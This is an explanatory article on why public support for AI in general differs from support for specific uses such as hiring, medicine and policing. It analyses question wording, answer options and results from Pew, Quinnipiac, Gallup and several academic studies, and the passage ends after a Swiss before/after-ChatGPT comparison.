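# Public support for AI in general and for specific uses: why survey answers differ

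## General and specific questions about AI, and why their answers can differ

Some survey questions are about artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole, for instance whether it will do more good than harm. Others are about particular uses, such as reading medical scans or sorting job applications. The same people often answer the two kinds of question differently. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, while 43% expected it to do so in health care. Both questions had the same answer options.

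Support rose here when the question turned from the idea of the technology to the details, although it would be natural to guess that it would fall. The direction of the difference therefore should not be assumed. The cause matters too, because people act on these numbers. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys mostly from North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) count AI developers among the readers of such research, since it can inform how their systems should behave. A developer who looked only at general opinion could draw different conclusions than one who looked at opinion on AI in hiring or policing.

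### How to measure the difference

A general question asks about AI as a whole, while a use-specific question names a task and a setting. Quinnipiac's item on health care falls somewhere in between, since health care includes everything from booking appointments to surgery. An earlier poll in the series, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), included a fully use-specific item, which asked whether respondents would be comfortable with companies using an AI tool to screen job applications.

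The general-specific gap puts a single number on the difference:

gap = G − (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ)

G is the percentage who approve on the general question. S₁ to Sₙ are the percentages who approve of each use on a list, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. With equal weights, the part in brackets is the plain average. A positive gap means AI in general is more popular than the listed uses, and a negative gap means the opposite.

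The comparison depends heavily on which uses a survey lists. Suppose that 50% of a population approve of AI in general, and that 80%, 65%, 50%, 30% and 25% approve of five specific uses.

| Uses on the list (invented figures) | Average approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 50% | 0 |
| The last three (50, 30, 25) | 35% | +15 points |
| The first three (80, 65, 50) | 65% | −15 points |

Everyone in this population holds the same opinions in every row. Yet one pollster could report that support collapses when people hear the details and another that it climbs, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. Changing the weights can also change the result, even if no use is dropped. If an analyst gives the two most popular uses weights of 0.4 and 0.3, perhaps because people encounter them most often, and gives each of the others 0.1, the average becomes 62% and the gap −12 points. Whoever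 chooses the list also chooses the weights, often without noticing, because equal weighting is a choice too. There is no agreed, complete list of AI uses from which to draw a fair sample.

The gap is also a difference between totals, so it doesn't show how many people answered the two questions differently. If 50% approve of AI in general and 50% approve of a specific use, the two groups may be the same people or have nobody in common.

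### Two older cases

Political scientists encountered this problem long before AI. For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) interviewed a random 1% of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Agreement with abstract statements, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, ranged from 94.7% to 98.0%. They then asked the same voters about ten applications of these principles, including whether only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-supported projects and whether an admitted Communist should be free to make a speech in favour of Communism. Agreement did not reach 90% on any of the ten. Most voters in Ann Arbor contradicted the principles on four of them, and most voters in Tallahassee did so on six.

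The sample came from two university towns, so it does not represent the United States. It had too many highly educated voters, who stuck to the principles more than others did, so the bias probably worked against the finding. Femia later challenged the study on theoretical and empirical grounds in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* (1979). Prothro and Grigg themselves suspected that some of their specific questions had introduced a new subject. They inferred that voters who refused a Communist the right to speak were reacting to Communists and not to free speech.

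Research on race has found a similar gap. Dixon, Durrheim and Thomae (2017), in *The principle-implementation gap in attitudes towards racial inequality*, review evidence that white Americans accept equality as an ideal but reject measures meant to achieve it. The leading explanations attribute this to prejudice. *Policy calibration and policy acceptability* (2024), a review of general and specific policy attitudes, summarises a rival explanation based on people holding several basic values at once. On this account, a principle lets people endorse one value without giving up another, whereas a policy makes them trade one against another. *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans' Diversity Attitudes* (2024) used nationally representative data and found that Americans of different races and parties favour diversity as a principle more than they favour policies to promote it.

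Prothro and Grigg could call an answer wrong because they took their specific applications to follow from the general principles. People who pay no tax, for example, are still citizens, so a principle about all citizens covers them. A general opinion about AI does not imply a particular answer about each use in this way. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm can, without contradiction, oppose letting it dismiss workers, so a gap between general and specific answers is not in itself a sign of confusion or hypocrisy.

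### What people take "AI" to mean

Answers to general and specific questions may differ because the questions are about different things. A specific question names the use to be judged, while a general question leaves respondents to decide what "AI" refers to, and they decide differently. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of 5,119 US adults named chatbots as the first type of AI that came to mind. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In the full results, published in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), few people thought first of uses that pollsters often ask about, such as medicine (1%), work and jobs (1%) and driverless cars (fewer than 0.5%). Some 4% gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a technology. Someone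 who thinks of chatbots first may still consider other uses, such as medicine, before judging AI in general.

People also disagree about what counts as AI. When YouGov gave Americans ten examples of AI in August 2023, 63% recognised a tool that analyses medical images as AI, and 46% recognised a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep. Many of the others, if asked about AI in radiology, would be judging something they don't consider AI. In a companion poll that offered a list of ten technologies, robotic automation was the most common first association with AI, at 20%, ahead of text generators at 13%. Pew's question was open-ended, so comparing the two polls doesn't measure how associations have changed since then, but the rise of chatbots has probably changed what people think of when they hear "AI".

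Studies using other methods also suggest that people think of AI in varied ways. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected Americans' metaphors for AI and sorted them into 20 main groups. The two largest, tools and brains, each held only 10%. In *Welcome to the brave new world* (2025), workers defined AI in terms of efficiency and automation, while the general public thought of everyday technologies. Early research for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) suggested that the public did not have a good understanding of what AI is or how it works, and the team ran a pilot survey on definitions before its experiments.

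None of this shows that what respondents have in mind changes their answers. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, comes closer. In October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 US adults a general question, whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of respondents who had considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers, but the interviews don't support so strong a claim. People explained their answers only after giving them, so someone who already disliked AI may have thought of job losses afterwards as a reason.

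A general question may call for a different kind of judgement from a specific one. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) separates willingness to use an AI system, willingness to hand it a decision, and the belief that society should adopt it. The paper places the World Values Survey's question, whether AI is good or bad for humanity, closest to the belief about society. In provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, the strongest predictor of a favourable answer was optimism about science and technology in general. That optimism may not be a good guide to what the same person thinks of an AI system that screens loan applications.

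If answers to general and specific questions differ because people are picturing different things, the gap should shrink when everyone has the same thing in mind, and a person's general answer should be close to their opinion of whatever they pictured. Support should also still differ between uses when every question has the same wording.

### Wording, abstract thinking and unformed opinion

Wording could change the answers even if everybody pictured the same system. A framing effect is a change in answers caused only by how a question presents a matter. In 2025 the pollster Ipsos asked Americans whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, which calls for a judgment, while Pew asked whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, which calls for a feeling. Second Raven criticizes journalists and policymakers for citing both as measures of the same opinion. Labels matter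 too, since "algorithm", "robot" and "computer program" may each suggest something different. If framing is the cause, answers should shift when researchers reword a question about the same use, and the gap between general and use-specific questions should close when they share a wording.

General questions may also put people in a more abstract frame of mind. According to construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people represent near and distant things, abstract thinking favours goals over practical drawbacks. A person might think of cures when asked about AI in medicine, but of a missed tumour when asked about AI that reads their own scan. *Policy calibration and policy acceptability* cites a parallel from energy research, in which Sütterlin and Siegrist found that renewable energy was popular in the abstract but less so in its specifics, because specifics led people to consider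 more of the disadvantages. If the same applies to AI, the gap should usually be positive, and a given use should lose support as people picture it more concretely. Quinnipiac's two answers differ in the opposite direction, so abstract thinking cannot be the only explanation. The same review describes how details might raise support, using the hypothetical example of a plan to phase out fossil-fuel heating that would alarm many households until they heard about compensation. For AI, a promise that a doctor will check every result might have a similar effect.

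Alternatively, many respondents may have no opinion to report. The political scientists Philip Converse and John Zaller argued that people often make up an answer on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. If so, the same person should answer differently a few weeks later, small cues should have large effects, and information should move opinion easily. But unformed opinion alone does not create a gap. If everyone answered at random, approval would be about 50% on both general and specific questions. A consistent gap requires something in the questions that pushes people one way, such as an alarming word in the description of a use. The strongest version of the argument also looks too pessimistic, since research cited in *Policy calibration and policy acceptability* found that 20% to 40% of the public has stable and consistent policy views. That still leaves a majority without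 them, and there is no obvious reason to expect stable views to be more common on AI than on older political issues.

### The list and the answer options

The remaining explanation is that the survey itself creates the gap. The choice of uses can affect its size, as the invented example showed, and so can the answer options. Quinnipiac's 2025 poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in daily life, but asked for a yes or no about comfort with AI that screens job applications. Someone might expect more good than harm and still feel uncomfortable with that use, so subtracting one percentage from the other compares two different thresholds. Pew's general question about society, as Gottfried and colleagues report it, adds an option for people who expect equally positive and negative effects. Some respondents who might otherwise have leaned to one side choose that option, which lowers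 the positive share without any change in opinion.

If the gap is an artefact of this sort, it should shrink when all the questions offer the same answer options. It should also change size, or even reverse, when the list of uses changes, while opinion of each use stays the same.

### Which studies could tell the explanations apart

All five explanations could be true at once, and several lead to the same headline figure, so comparing two percentages cannot show which ones apply. A split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question, can help distinguish them. If the halves judge the same use under different wordings, a difference is a framing effect. If they get the same question with different answer options, a difference points to an artefact. Researchers can also define AI for only one half before asking the general question, then see whether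 approval moves towards people's opinion of the thing defined. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) recommends varying definitions in roughly this way, because people who worry about AI decisions may be imagining a far more autonomous system than the one being asked about.

To test whether abstract thinking changes people's answers, a survey has to keep the use fixed and vary only the level of abstraction. One group might read about what a screening tool is for and another about how it works. But a description of how the tool works tends to add facts about what can go wrong, so the groups would differ in information as well as abstraction. A clean test therefore gives both groups the same facts.

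Vignette experiments ask people to judge short cases whose features the researcher varies at random. They show which differences between uses matter to people, such as whether a human reviews the decision. Testing how the choice of uses affects the gap between general and specific answers requires a survey in which the same respondents judge many uses on the same scale. An analyst can then recalculate the gap for thousands of shorter lists and different weights. If the gap has the same sign in nearly all of these calculations, its direction depends little on which uses the survey listed.

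Researchers can test for unformed opinions by asking the same people the same question again. They can also inform people before asking again, as in a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after balanced reading and discussion. But a changed answer may come from a respondent who never had an opinion, or from one who thought of a chatbot in the first interview and a robot in the second. Asking people at both interviews what they had in mind would help to separate these explanations.

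## Opinion polls that ask both kinds of question

Older polls give some support to the belief that people approve of AI in general but not once they hear the details. For *Artificial Intelligence across Europe*, Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,006 people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain and Sweden. The questionnaire briefly defined AI and then asked how far people approved of it on a five-point scale, and 63.4% approved or strongly approved. It later described two systems. One screens CVs and chooses which candidates get an interview, and 44.7% said they would be fairly or very comfortable with it. The other is a smart meter that recommends ways to save energy and passes on personalised offers from suppliers, and 58.3% said they would be comfortable with it.

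These figures come from interviews in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The respondents had chosen to join an online panel, and the sample contained too many graduates, although about half of the respondents said they knew little or nothing about AI. Approval of AI was almost 80% in Romania and Spain but below 50% in France.

Even in 2021, some uses of AI had slightly more support than AI as a whole. The same survey asked about AI in ten sectors, again on a five-point approval scale, and about 67% approved of its use in law enforcement and in environmental work. Human resources had the lowest approval, at 47.3%. That is close to the 44.7% for CV screening, so changing the wording from "approve" to "comfortable" probably explains little of the low figure for CV screening.

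### Quinnipiac's poll of April 2025

Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,562 US adults from 3 to 7 April 2025. Interviewers asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives, in education and in medical advances. They also asked whether respondents would "be comfortable with an AI tool being used" for each of four tasks.

| Question | More good / comfortable | More harm / not comfortable | No opinion |
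|---|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day life | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Education | 32% | 54% | 15% |
| Medical advances | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| Screening health insurance claims | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| Screening loan applications | 27% | 67% | 6% |
| Screening job applications | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| Helping police to identify suspects | 53% | 42% | 5% |

The four tasks average 33%, five points below the 38% for daily life, but that difference is unreliable because the questions offered different answer options. Far more people had no opinion about daily life than about the tasks. Excluding people with no opinion raises the daily-life figure to 46% and the task average to 35%, which widens the gap to 11 points.

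The pollster also chose the four tasks, three of which involve screening people's applications or claims. Without police identification, the average falls to 27%. If the poll had asked only about police identification, the specific figure would have been 15 points above the general one.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. In the published questionnaire, the four tasks come after questions about whether businesses are open enough about their use of AI, whether the government regulates it enough, and whether its developers represent the respondent's interests. About 73% said that businesses were not transparent enough, and having just said so may have made them less willing to say they were comfortable with an AI tool.

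Comparisons between groups of respondents are safer, because everyone heard the same questions with the same answer options. Among people who used AI tools very often, 74% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, but an average of only 47% were comfortable with each of the four tasks. Among people who never used AI tools, the figures were 20% and 24%. The gap between the two groups was 54 points on the general question but only 23 points on the average for the tasks. People probably based their answers about daily life partly on how useful they found AI themselves, which has little to do with whether an insurer should use it to screen claims.

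Republicans and Democrats also differed more on the specific tasks than on the general question. Almost equal shares, 36% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats, expected more good than harm in daily life. But an average of 40.5% of Republicans were comfortable with each of the four tasks, compared with about 26% of Democrats. The gap was widest on police identification, which 66% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats accepted.

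### American opinion of AI as a whole in 2026

General opinion in the United States has become more negative since then. When Quinnipiac University repeated its question about daily life in March 2026, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm than good. In its September 2026 poll, the figures were 34% and 53%. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the positive share fell by only four points, while the negative share rose by 11 as fewer people declined to give an opinion. The general-specific gap uses only the percentage who approve, so it would miss most of this change.

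Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), from the research website Our World in Data, compares five US surveys. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. The surveys used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. They were Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June, Gallup and Bentley University's of 3,270 in May, Quinnipiac's of 1,397 in March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's of 1,320 in June and July, and an Ipsos survey of 2,545 in October for ABC News and The Washington Post. Strong views in the Ipsos survey were also more often negative, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 2% calling it extremely good.

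The surveys differ much more on how many Americans are positive. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% thought AI did more harm than good, 9% thought it did more good than harm, and 52% said it did equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac offered no such middle answer, and 34% of its respondents were positive.

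Roser links the low positive shares to the middle answer. Quinnipiac's positive share is 25 points higher than Gallup's, while its negative share is 16 points higher. A middle answer may therefore attract more people who would otherwise lean towards AI than people who would lean against it.

The comparison is imperfect because Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, and people are more hopeful about themselves than about society. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, but 23% expected a positive effect on themselves. Both questions had the same answer options, including a middle one. That seven-point difference could explain some of the 25-point gap between Gallup and Quinnipiac, but probably not most of it.

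Many people are also both excited and concerned about AI. Quinnipiac's March poll asked about the two feelings in separate questions, and 35% said they were at least somewhat excited while 80% were at least somewhat concerned. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of the sample must have been both. When Pew asks which feeling is stronger, people have to choose one or take the middle answer.

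Opinion is clearer on the speed of development. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew had found 63% in February.

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked. A result from one country may therefore not hold in another, even if the questions are identical.

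When few people approve of AI in general, support for a specific use cannot be much lower, because approval cannot go below zero. Europe's general approval of 63.4% in 2021 left room for a large drop. From Pew's 9%, support can drop by at most nine points, and most named uses will look popular by comparison.

For example, Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 19% of respondents to the same Bentley-Gallup survey viewed the use of AI to make advertisements positively and 49% viewed it negatively. Both shares were ten points higher than for AI in general, which 9% thought did more good than harm and 39% thought did more harm than good. Only 32% were neutral about the advertisements, whereas 52% chose the middle answer about AI in general. By the definition of the gap, AI-made advertisements are more popular than AI, but it would be misleading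 to say that Americans like them better, because the balance of opinion was 30 points negative on both questions.

### The same answer options for AI as a whole and for ten areas

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows a fairer comparison because it offers the same answers, from "very positive" to "very negative", for both kinds of question. In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults what effect AI would have on the country over the next 20 years. It then asked about AI's effect on ten areas of life, with each respondent rating five. These areas are broader than specific uses, but the percentages can be compared directly.

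The general and specific questions got similar answers. Some 17% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with an average of about 20% across the ten specific areas. The difference came entirely from medical care, where 44% expected a positive effect. No other area got above 24%, and the average without medical care was 17%. Negative answers were also similar, at 35% for the country and an average of 36% for the areas.

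The main change was in the middle of the scale. While 33% of respondents expected AI to be equally good and bad for the country, on average only 23% gave that answer about a specific area. Some of the others gave a positive or negative answer instead, and more of them said they were not sure. This makes sense if people use the middle answer to sum up mixed views. Someone who is hopeful about AI in medicine and worried about its effect on elections can call it equally good and bad overall, then give a positive or negative answer when asked about either one.

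Pew Research Center put the same questions to 1,013 AI experts, people who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, a chapter of the same report, shows that 56% of the experts expected a positive effect on the country. The share expecting a positive effect in each of the ten areas averaged about 45%, a gap of +11 points. The experts were not a random sample of their profession, but they answered the same questions as the public, so neither the wording nor the list of areas can explain why their gap was positive and the public's was slightly negative.

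One possible reason is that general answers exaggerate the differences between groups. Experts were 39 points more positive than the public about AI's effect on the country, but only about 26 points more positive, on average, about its effect on specific areas. Few people in either group were positive about some areas. For example, just 11% of experts and 9% of the public thought AI would be good for elections. When the question changes from AI in general to elections, support therefore falls more among enthusiasts than among sceptics.

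The other polls fit this explanation. Europeans in 2021 and frequent users of AI tools in 2025 had favourable opinions of AI in general but less favourable opinions of many of the uses they were asked about. People who never used AI tools had a low opinion of AI in general, and their average for the four tasks was slightly higher. The claim that support drops when people hear the details may therefore be true mainly of people who already like AI, who are now a minority in the United States.

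### Three general questions and one list of uses

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 and included questions about named tasks. Its results illustrate how much the comparison between general and specific support depends on which questions an analyst pairs. Pew asked "How much of a role do you think artificial intelligence (AI) should play" in ten activities, with each half of the sample asked about five. Respondents could answer a big role, a small role, no role at all or not sure.

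Support varied widely by activity. Most respondents accepted at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather (74%), searching for financial crimes (70%) and for fraud in benefit claims (70%), developing medicines (66%) and identifying suspects (61%). Fewer than half accepted it for mental health support (45%), jury selection (33%), deciding how to govern the country (27%), judging whether two people could fall in love (19%) or giving advice about faith in God (11%). Across the ten activities, an average of 48% accepted at least a small role for AI, and 18% wanted it to play a big one.

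The Pew survey also had several questions that could measure general support for AI, and the gap between general support and support for specific uses depends on which one is chosen. 10% of people were more excited than concerned about AI, but 25% rated its benefits for society as high or very high. When asked how much they would let AI help with day-to-day tasks, 13% said a lot and another 60% said a little.

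| General question and answer counted as approval | General figure | Gap if approval of a use means a big role (18%) | Gap if it means a big or small role (48%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | −8 points | −38 points |
| Benefits for society high or very high | 25% | +7 points | −23 points |
| Would let AI assist with daily tasks a lot | 13% | −5 points | −35 points |
| Would let AI assist with daily tasks a lot or a little | 73% | +55 points | +25 points |

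The eight gaps run from −38 to +55 points, even though they all come from a single survey with one list of uses and equal weights. Some of the pairings are clearly unfair, such as comparing people who would accept a little help from AI with people who want it to play a big role. But even the best-matched pairings give different gaps, with −5 points for "a lot" against "a big role" and +25 for "a lot or a little" against "a big or small role". Most people would accept a little help with their own tasks, and many of them want AI kept out of matchmaking and religion altogether.

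### Which uses do better and worse than AI in general

The next table compares the share of positive answers to a general question with the share for each area or use in the same survey. A † marks items whose answer options differed from those of the general question. Differences of one or two points are within sampling error.

| Survey | General figure | Below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scantamburlo and colleagues, eight European countries, June 2021 | 63% approve | Smart meter 58%†, human resources 47%, CV screening 45%† | Law enforcement 67%, environment 67% |
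| Pew Research Center, US, August 2024 | 17% expect a positive effect | News 10%, elections 9%, personal relationships 8% | Medical care 44%, schools 24%, how people do their jobs 23%, economy 21%, arts 20%, environment 20%, criminal justice 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, US, April 2025 | 38% expect more good | Education 32%, job applications 30%†, loans 27%†, insurance claims 23%† | Medical advances 59%, police identification 53%† |
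| Pew Research Center, US, June 2025 | 25% rate benefits as high | Identifying suspects 23%†, mental health support 11%†, jury selection 5%†, governing 4%†, matchmaking 3%†, faith 3%† | Weather 35%†, financial crime 35%†, benefit fraud 32%†, new medicines 31%† |
| Quinnipiac University, US, March 2026 | 34% expect more good | Education 27%, AI as one's supervisor 15%† | Military surveillance 45%†, health care 43%, choosing military targets 36%† |
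| Gallup, US, May 2026 | 9% say more good | | AI-made advertisements 19%† |

In every US survey that asked about medicine as a broad area or as research, support for using AI in it was higher than support for AI in general. Support is also high for using AI to search for fraud and financial crime. It is low for hiring, lending and insurance decisions, and for matters that people may consider private or political, such as relationships, faith and elections. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* describes a similar division. Americans were more comfortable with AI doing impersonal tasks such as proofreading and online searches than making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes or driving their taxis.

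Survey answers about AI in a broad area can hide strong disagreement about specific uses within it. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 59% expected AI to do more good than harm for medical advances, but only 23% were comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims. In June 2025, Pew asked people to imagine learning that AI had recommended a promising treatment their doctor had given them. Forty-five percent said they would feel worse about what the doctor had told them and 13% said they would feel better, although two thirds of the public accepted a role for AI in developing medicines.

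A small change in wording can also look like a change in opinion. Quinnipiac asked about "medical advances" in 2025 and "health care" in 2026, and the share expecting more good than harm fell from 59% to 43%. Over the same period, the figures for daily life and education, where the wording stayed the same, fell by only four and five points. "Advances" implies an improvement, so much of the 16-point fall may come from the new wording.

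Support also seems to depend on how much of the work AI does. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. In Quinnipiac's poll, about three in ten accepted AI for screening job and loan applications, which leaves room for a person to decide. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81% still preferred a combination of the two, and 3% wanted to rely on AI alone.

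### From totals to individuals and causes

Published totals give only a range for how many people answered two questions differently. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, between 21% and 59% of respondents were positive about medical advances but not about daily life. A pollster could find the exact share by cross-tabulating the two questions, but poll reports usually break answers down by age, party or income instead.

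Polls are better for tracking change, provided the wording stays the same. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell to 31% and then returned to 39%, almost exactly where it had started. Over the same period, the share who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, but hardly changed for making hiring recommendations. Thinking that AI does a task well is different from wanting it to do that task. Still, Americans' opinion of AI's abilities improved in several areas without a similar improvement in their overall opinion of AI.

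In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, comfort with AI was 23 points higher for police identification than for screening job applications, the next most accepted task. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggested that people may see police use as protecting society and the other uses as judging individuals. The wording may also matter, because the police question was worded as AI "assisting" officers, while the other three used "screen" for applications or claims. Personal experience is another possible explanation, since most respondents have applied for a job and few expect to be a suspect. The poll asked each question in only one form, so it cannot separate these explanations.

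## Studies in which the same people judge many uses of AI

Quinnipiac's four tasks were too few to show why people find some more acceptable than others. Some researchers have instead asked people to judge dozens of uses on a single scale, then looked for what the accepted uses have in common. Each respondent usually rates a random selection of the uses, which keeps the questionnaire short. Researchers can average the ratings by use, to see how popular each one is, and by person, to see how favourable each respondent is to AI.

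A simple formula separates the two:

rating of use j by person i = m + pᵢ + uⱼ + rᵢⱼ

The average of all ratings is m. The term pᵢ is person i's general leaning relative to other people's, and uⱼ is the popularity of use j relative to other uses. The remainder, rᵢⱼ, is the person's particular reaction to that use, plus chance. If uses differed little in popularity, pollsters could learn from a general question most of what they could learn from specific ones.

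### What accepted uses have in common

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate short statements about what AI will do in ten years' time. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements on how likely they were, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall, which the researchers treat as the statement's value. The table gives some of the average ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100.

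| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |
| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | 34 | −6 | 26 | 18 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| decides on medical treatments | 30 | 46 | 6 | −15 |
| decides who gets an important loan | 36 | 42 | −13 | −33 |
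| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 25 | 58 | −30 | −46 |
| determines warfare | 24 | 66 | −23 | −51 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 13 | 35 | −5 | −20 |

Only 16 of the 71 statements had a positive value. People thought that much of what the statements described would probably happen, but did not want it to. The average was low partly because the list mixed uses of AI with bad outcomes, such as AI destroying humanity, that nobody would be expected to favour. But most statements that named an ordinary task, such as teaching students or writing news, also had a negative value.

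How likely people thought a statement was had almost nothing to do with its value (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Risk and benefit, by contrast, predicted value very closely. With ratings expressed from −1 to +1, the researchers' equation is:

value = 0.012 − 0.490 × risk + 0.672 × benefit + 0.138 × risk × benefit

The equation gives −0.50 for hiring and 0.14 for medical diagnosis, close to the actual values of −0.46 and 0.16. The constant and the last term were not statistically significant, so the predictions depend almost entirely on risk and benefit, with benefit counting for more. This is consistent with the figures for self-driving cars, which people considered fairly risky but still rated slightly above zero.

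The equation explains 96.5% of the differences in average value between the 71 statements, but it would not necessarily predict one person's answer as well. Each average comes from about 230 people, whose disagreements largely cancel out. The published averages and standard deviations imply that only about 13% of the variation in individual value ratings lies between statements. The rest comes from differences between people, their reactions to particular statements, and chance. Respondents also rated risk, benefit and value together, so someone who disliked an idea may have rated it unfavorably on all three. The equation therefore cannot show that making a use safer would make it more popular.

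Ratings of risk and benefit also fail to capture some moral objections. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered 100 applications, half personal and half organisational. Each of the 589 US adults in the study judged 12 applications, either all personal or all organisational. For each one, they ticked whether it was risky, created benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average acceptability ranged from 1.31 for letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear bombs to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

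Two personal uses show that people judge AI on more than risk and benefit. Among respondents, 78% thought it risky to let AI buy and sell stocks for them, and 19% thought it risky to have AI make their dating profile more attractive. Similar shares saw a benefit in each (42% and 48%). Yet respondents rated stock trading more acceptable (4.00 against 3.23), probably because 84% called using AI on the dating profile dishonest, compared with 15% for stock trading.

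To test how well the five qualities predict acceptability, the researchers fitted an equation to 99 of the 100 applications, used it to predict the acceptability of the one left out, and repeated this for every application. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the differences in acceptability between applications. Predictions from risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%. The next table shows how much the equations predict average acceptability would change if the share of people ticking a quality rose from 0% to 100% and the other qualities stayed the same. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

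| Quality | Personal uses | Organisational uses | Ways of treating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 | −2.01 |
| Creates benefit | +2.72 | +1.05* | +0.26* |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 | −2.73 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 | −2.74 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.11* | −0.99 | −0.81* |

Perceived benefit mattered most for personal uses, where people choose the tool themselves. When an organisation uses AI on others, seeing a benefit to someone did much less to make it acceptable, and loss of accountability began to matter. This may help explain why polls find low support for AI in hiring, loans and insurance claims, where the organisation often gains most and the applicant bears the consequences of a mistake.

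Some of the 91.4% is probably circular, because people who reject a use may tick "dishonest" or "risky" to express dislike. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by measuring each quality separately among people who accepted an application and people who rejected it, then averaging the two. The qualities still explained 46.6% of the differences, so circularity could account for much of the result but not all of it. They had also chosen the five qualities because, of the 12 in a pilot survey, those five predicted best.

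In the American study, differences between applications accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual judgements, compared with about 13% in the German study. The American list ranged from common courtesy to nuclear war, and such a wide range would raise the share. How much judgements depend on the use rather than the person therefore also depends on which uses are on the list.

### Acceptance before and after ChatGPT

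*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* compares two surveys in Switzerland, one of 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and one of 1,488 people in July and August 2023. ChatGPT launched between the two. People in both surveys judged the use of AI in the same seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, making a medical diagnosis, choosing job candidates for interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. Everyone first read the same definition of AI, which excluded science-fiction robots.

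Across the seven decisions, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share calling it "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. The share wanting only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Average acceptance fell significantly for four or five of the seven decisions (the paper gives both counts), and "definitely acceptable" answers became less common for all seven. In both years, acceptance was lowest for releasing prisoners, ending therapy and choosing job candidates, and much higher for decisions about fake news and insurance premiums.

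On the two medical decisions, women's acceptance fell more than men's. The ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Women, 2022 | Women, 2023 | Men, 2022 | Men, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 2.57 | 2.32 | 2.94 | 2.80 |
| Ending a therapy | 2.13 | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.07 |

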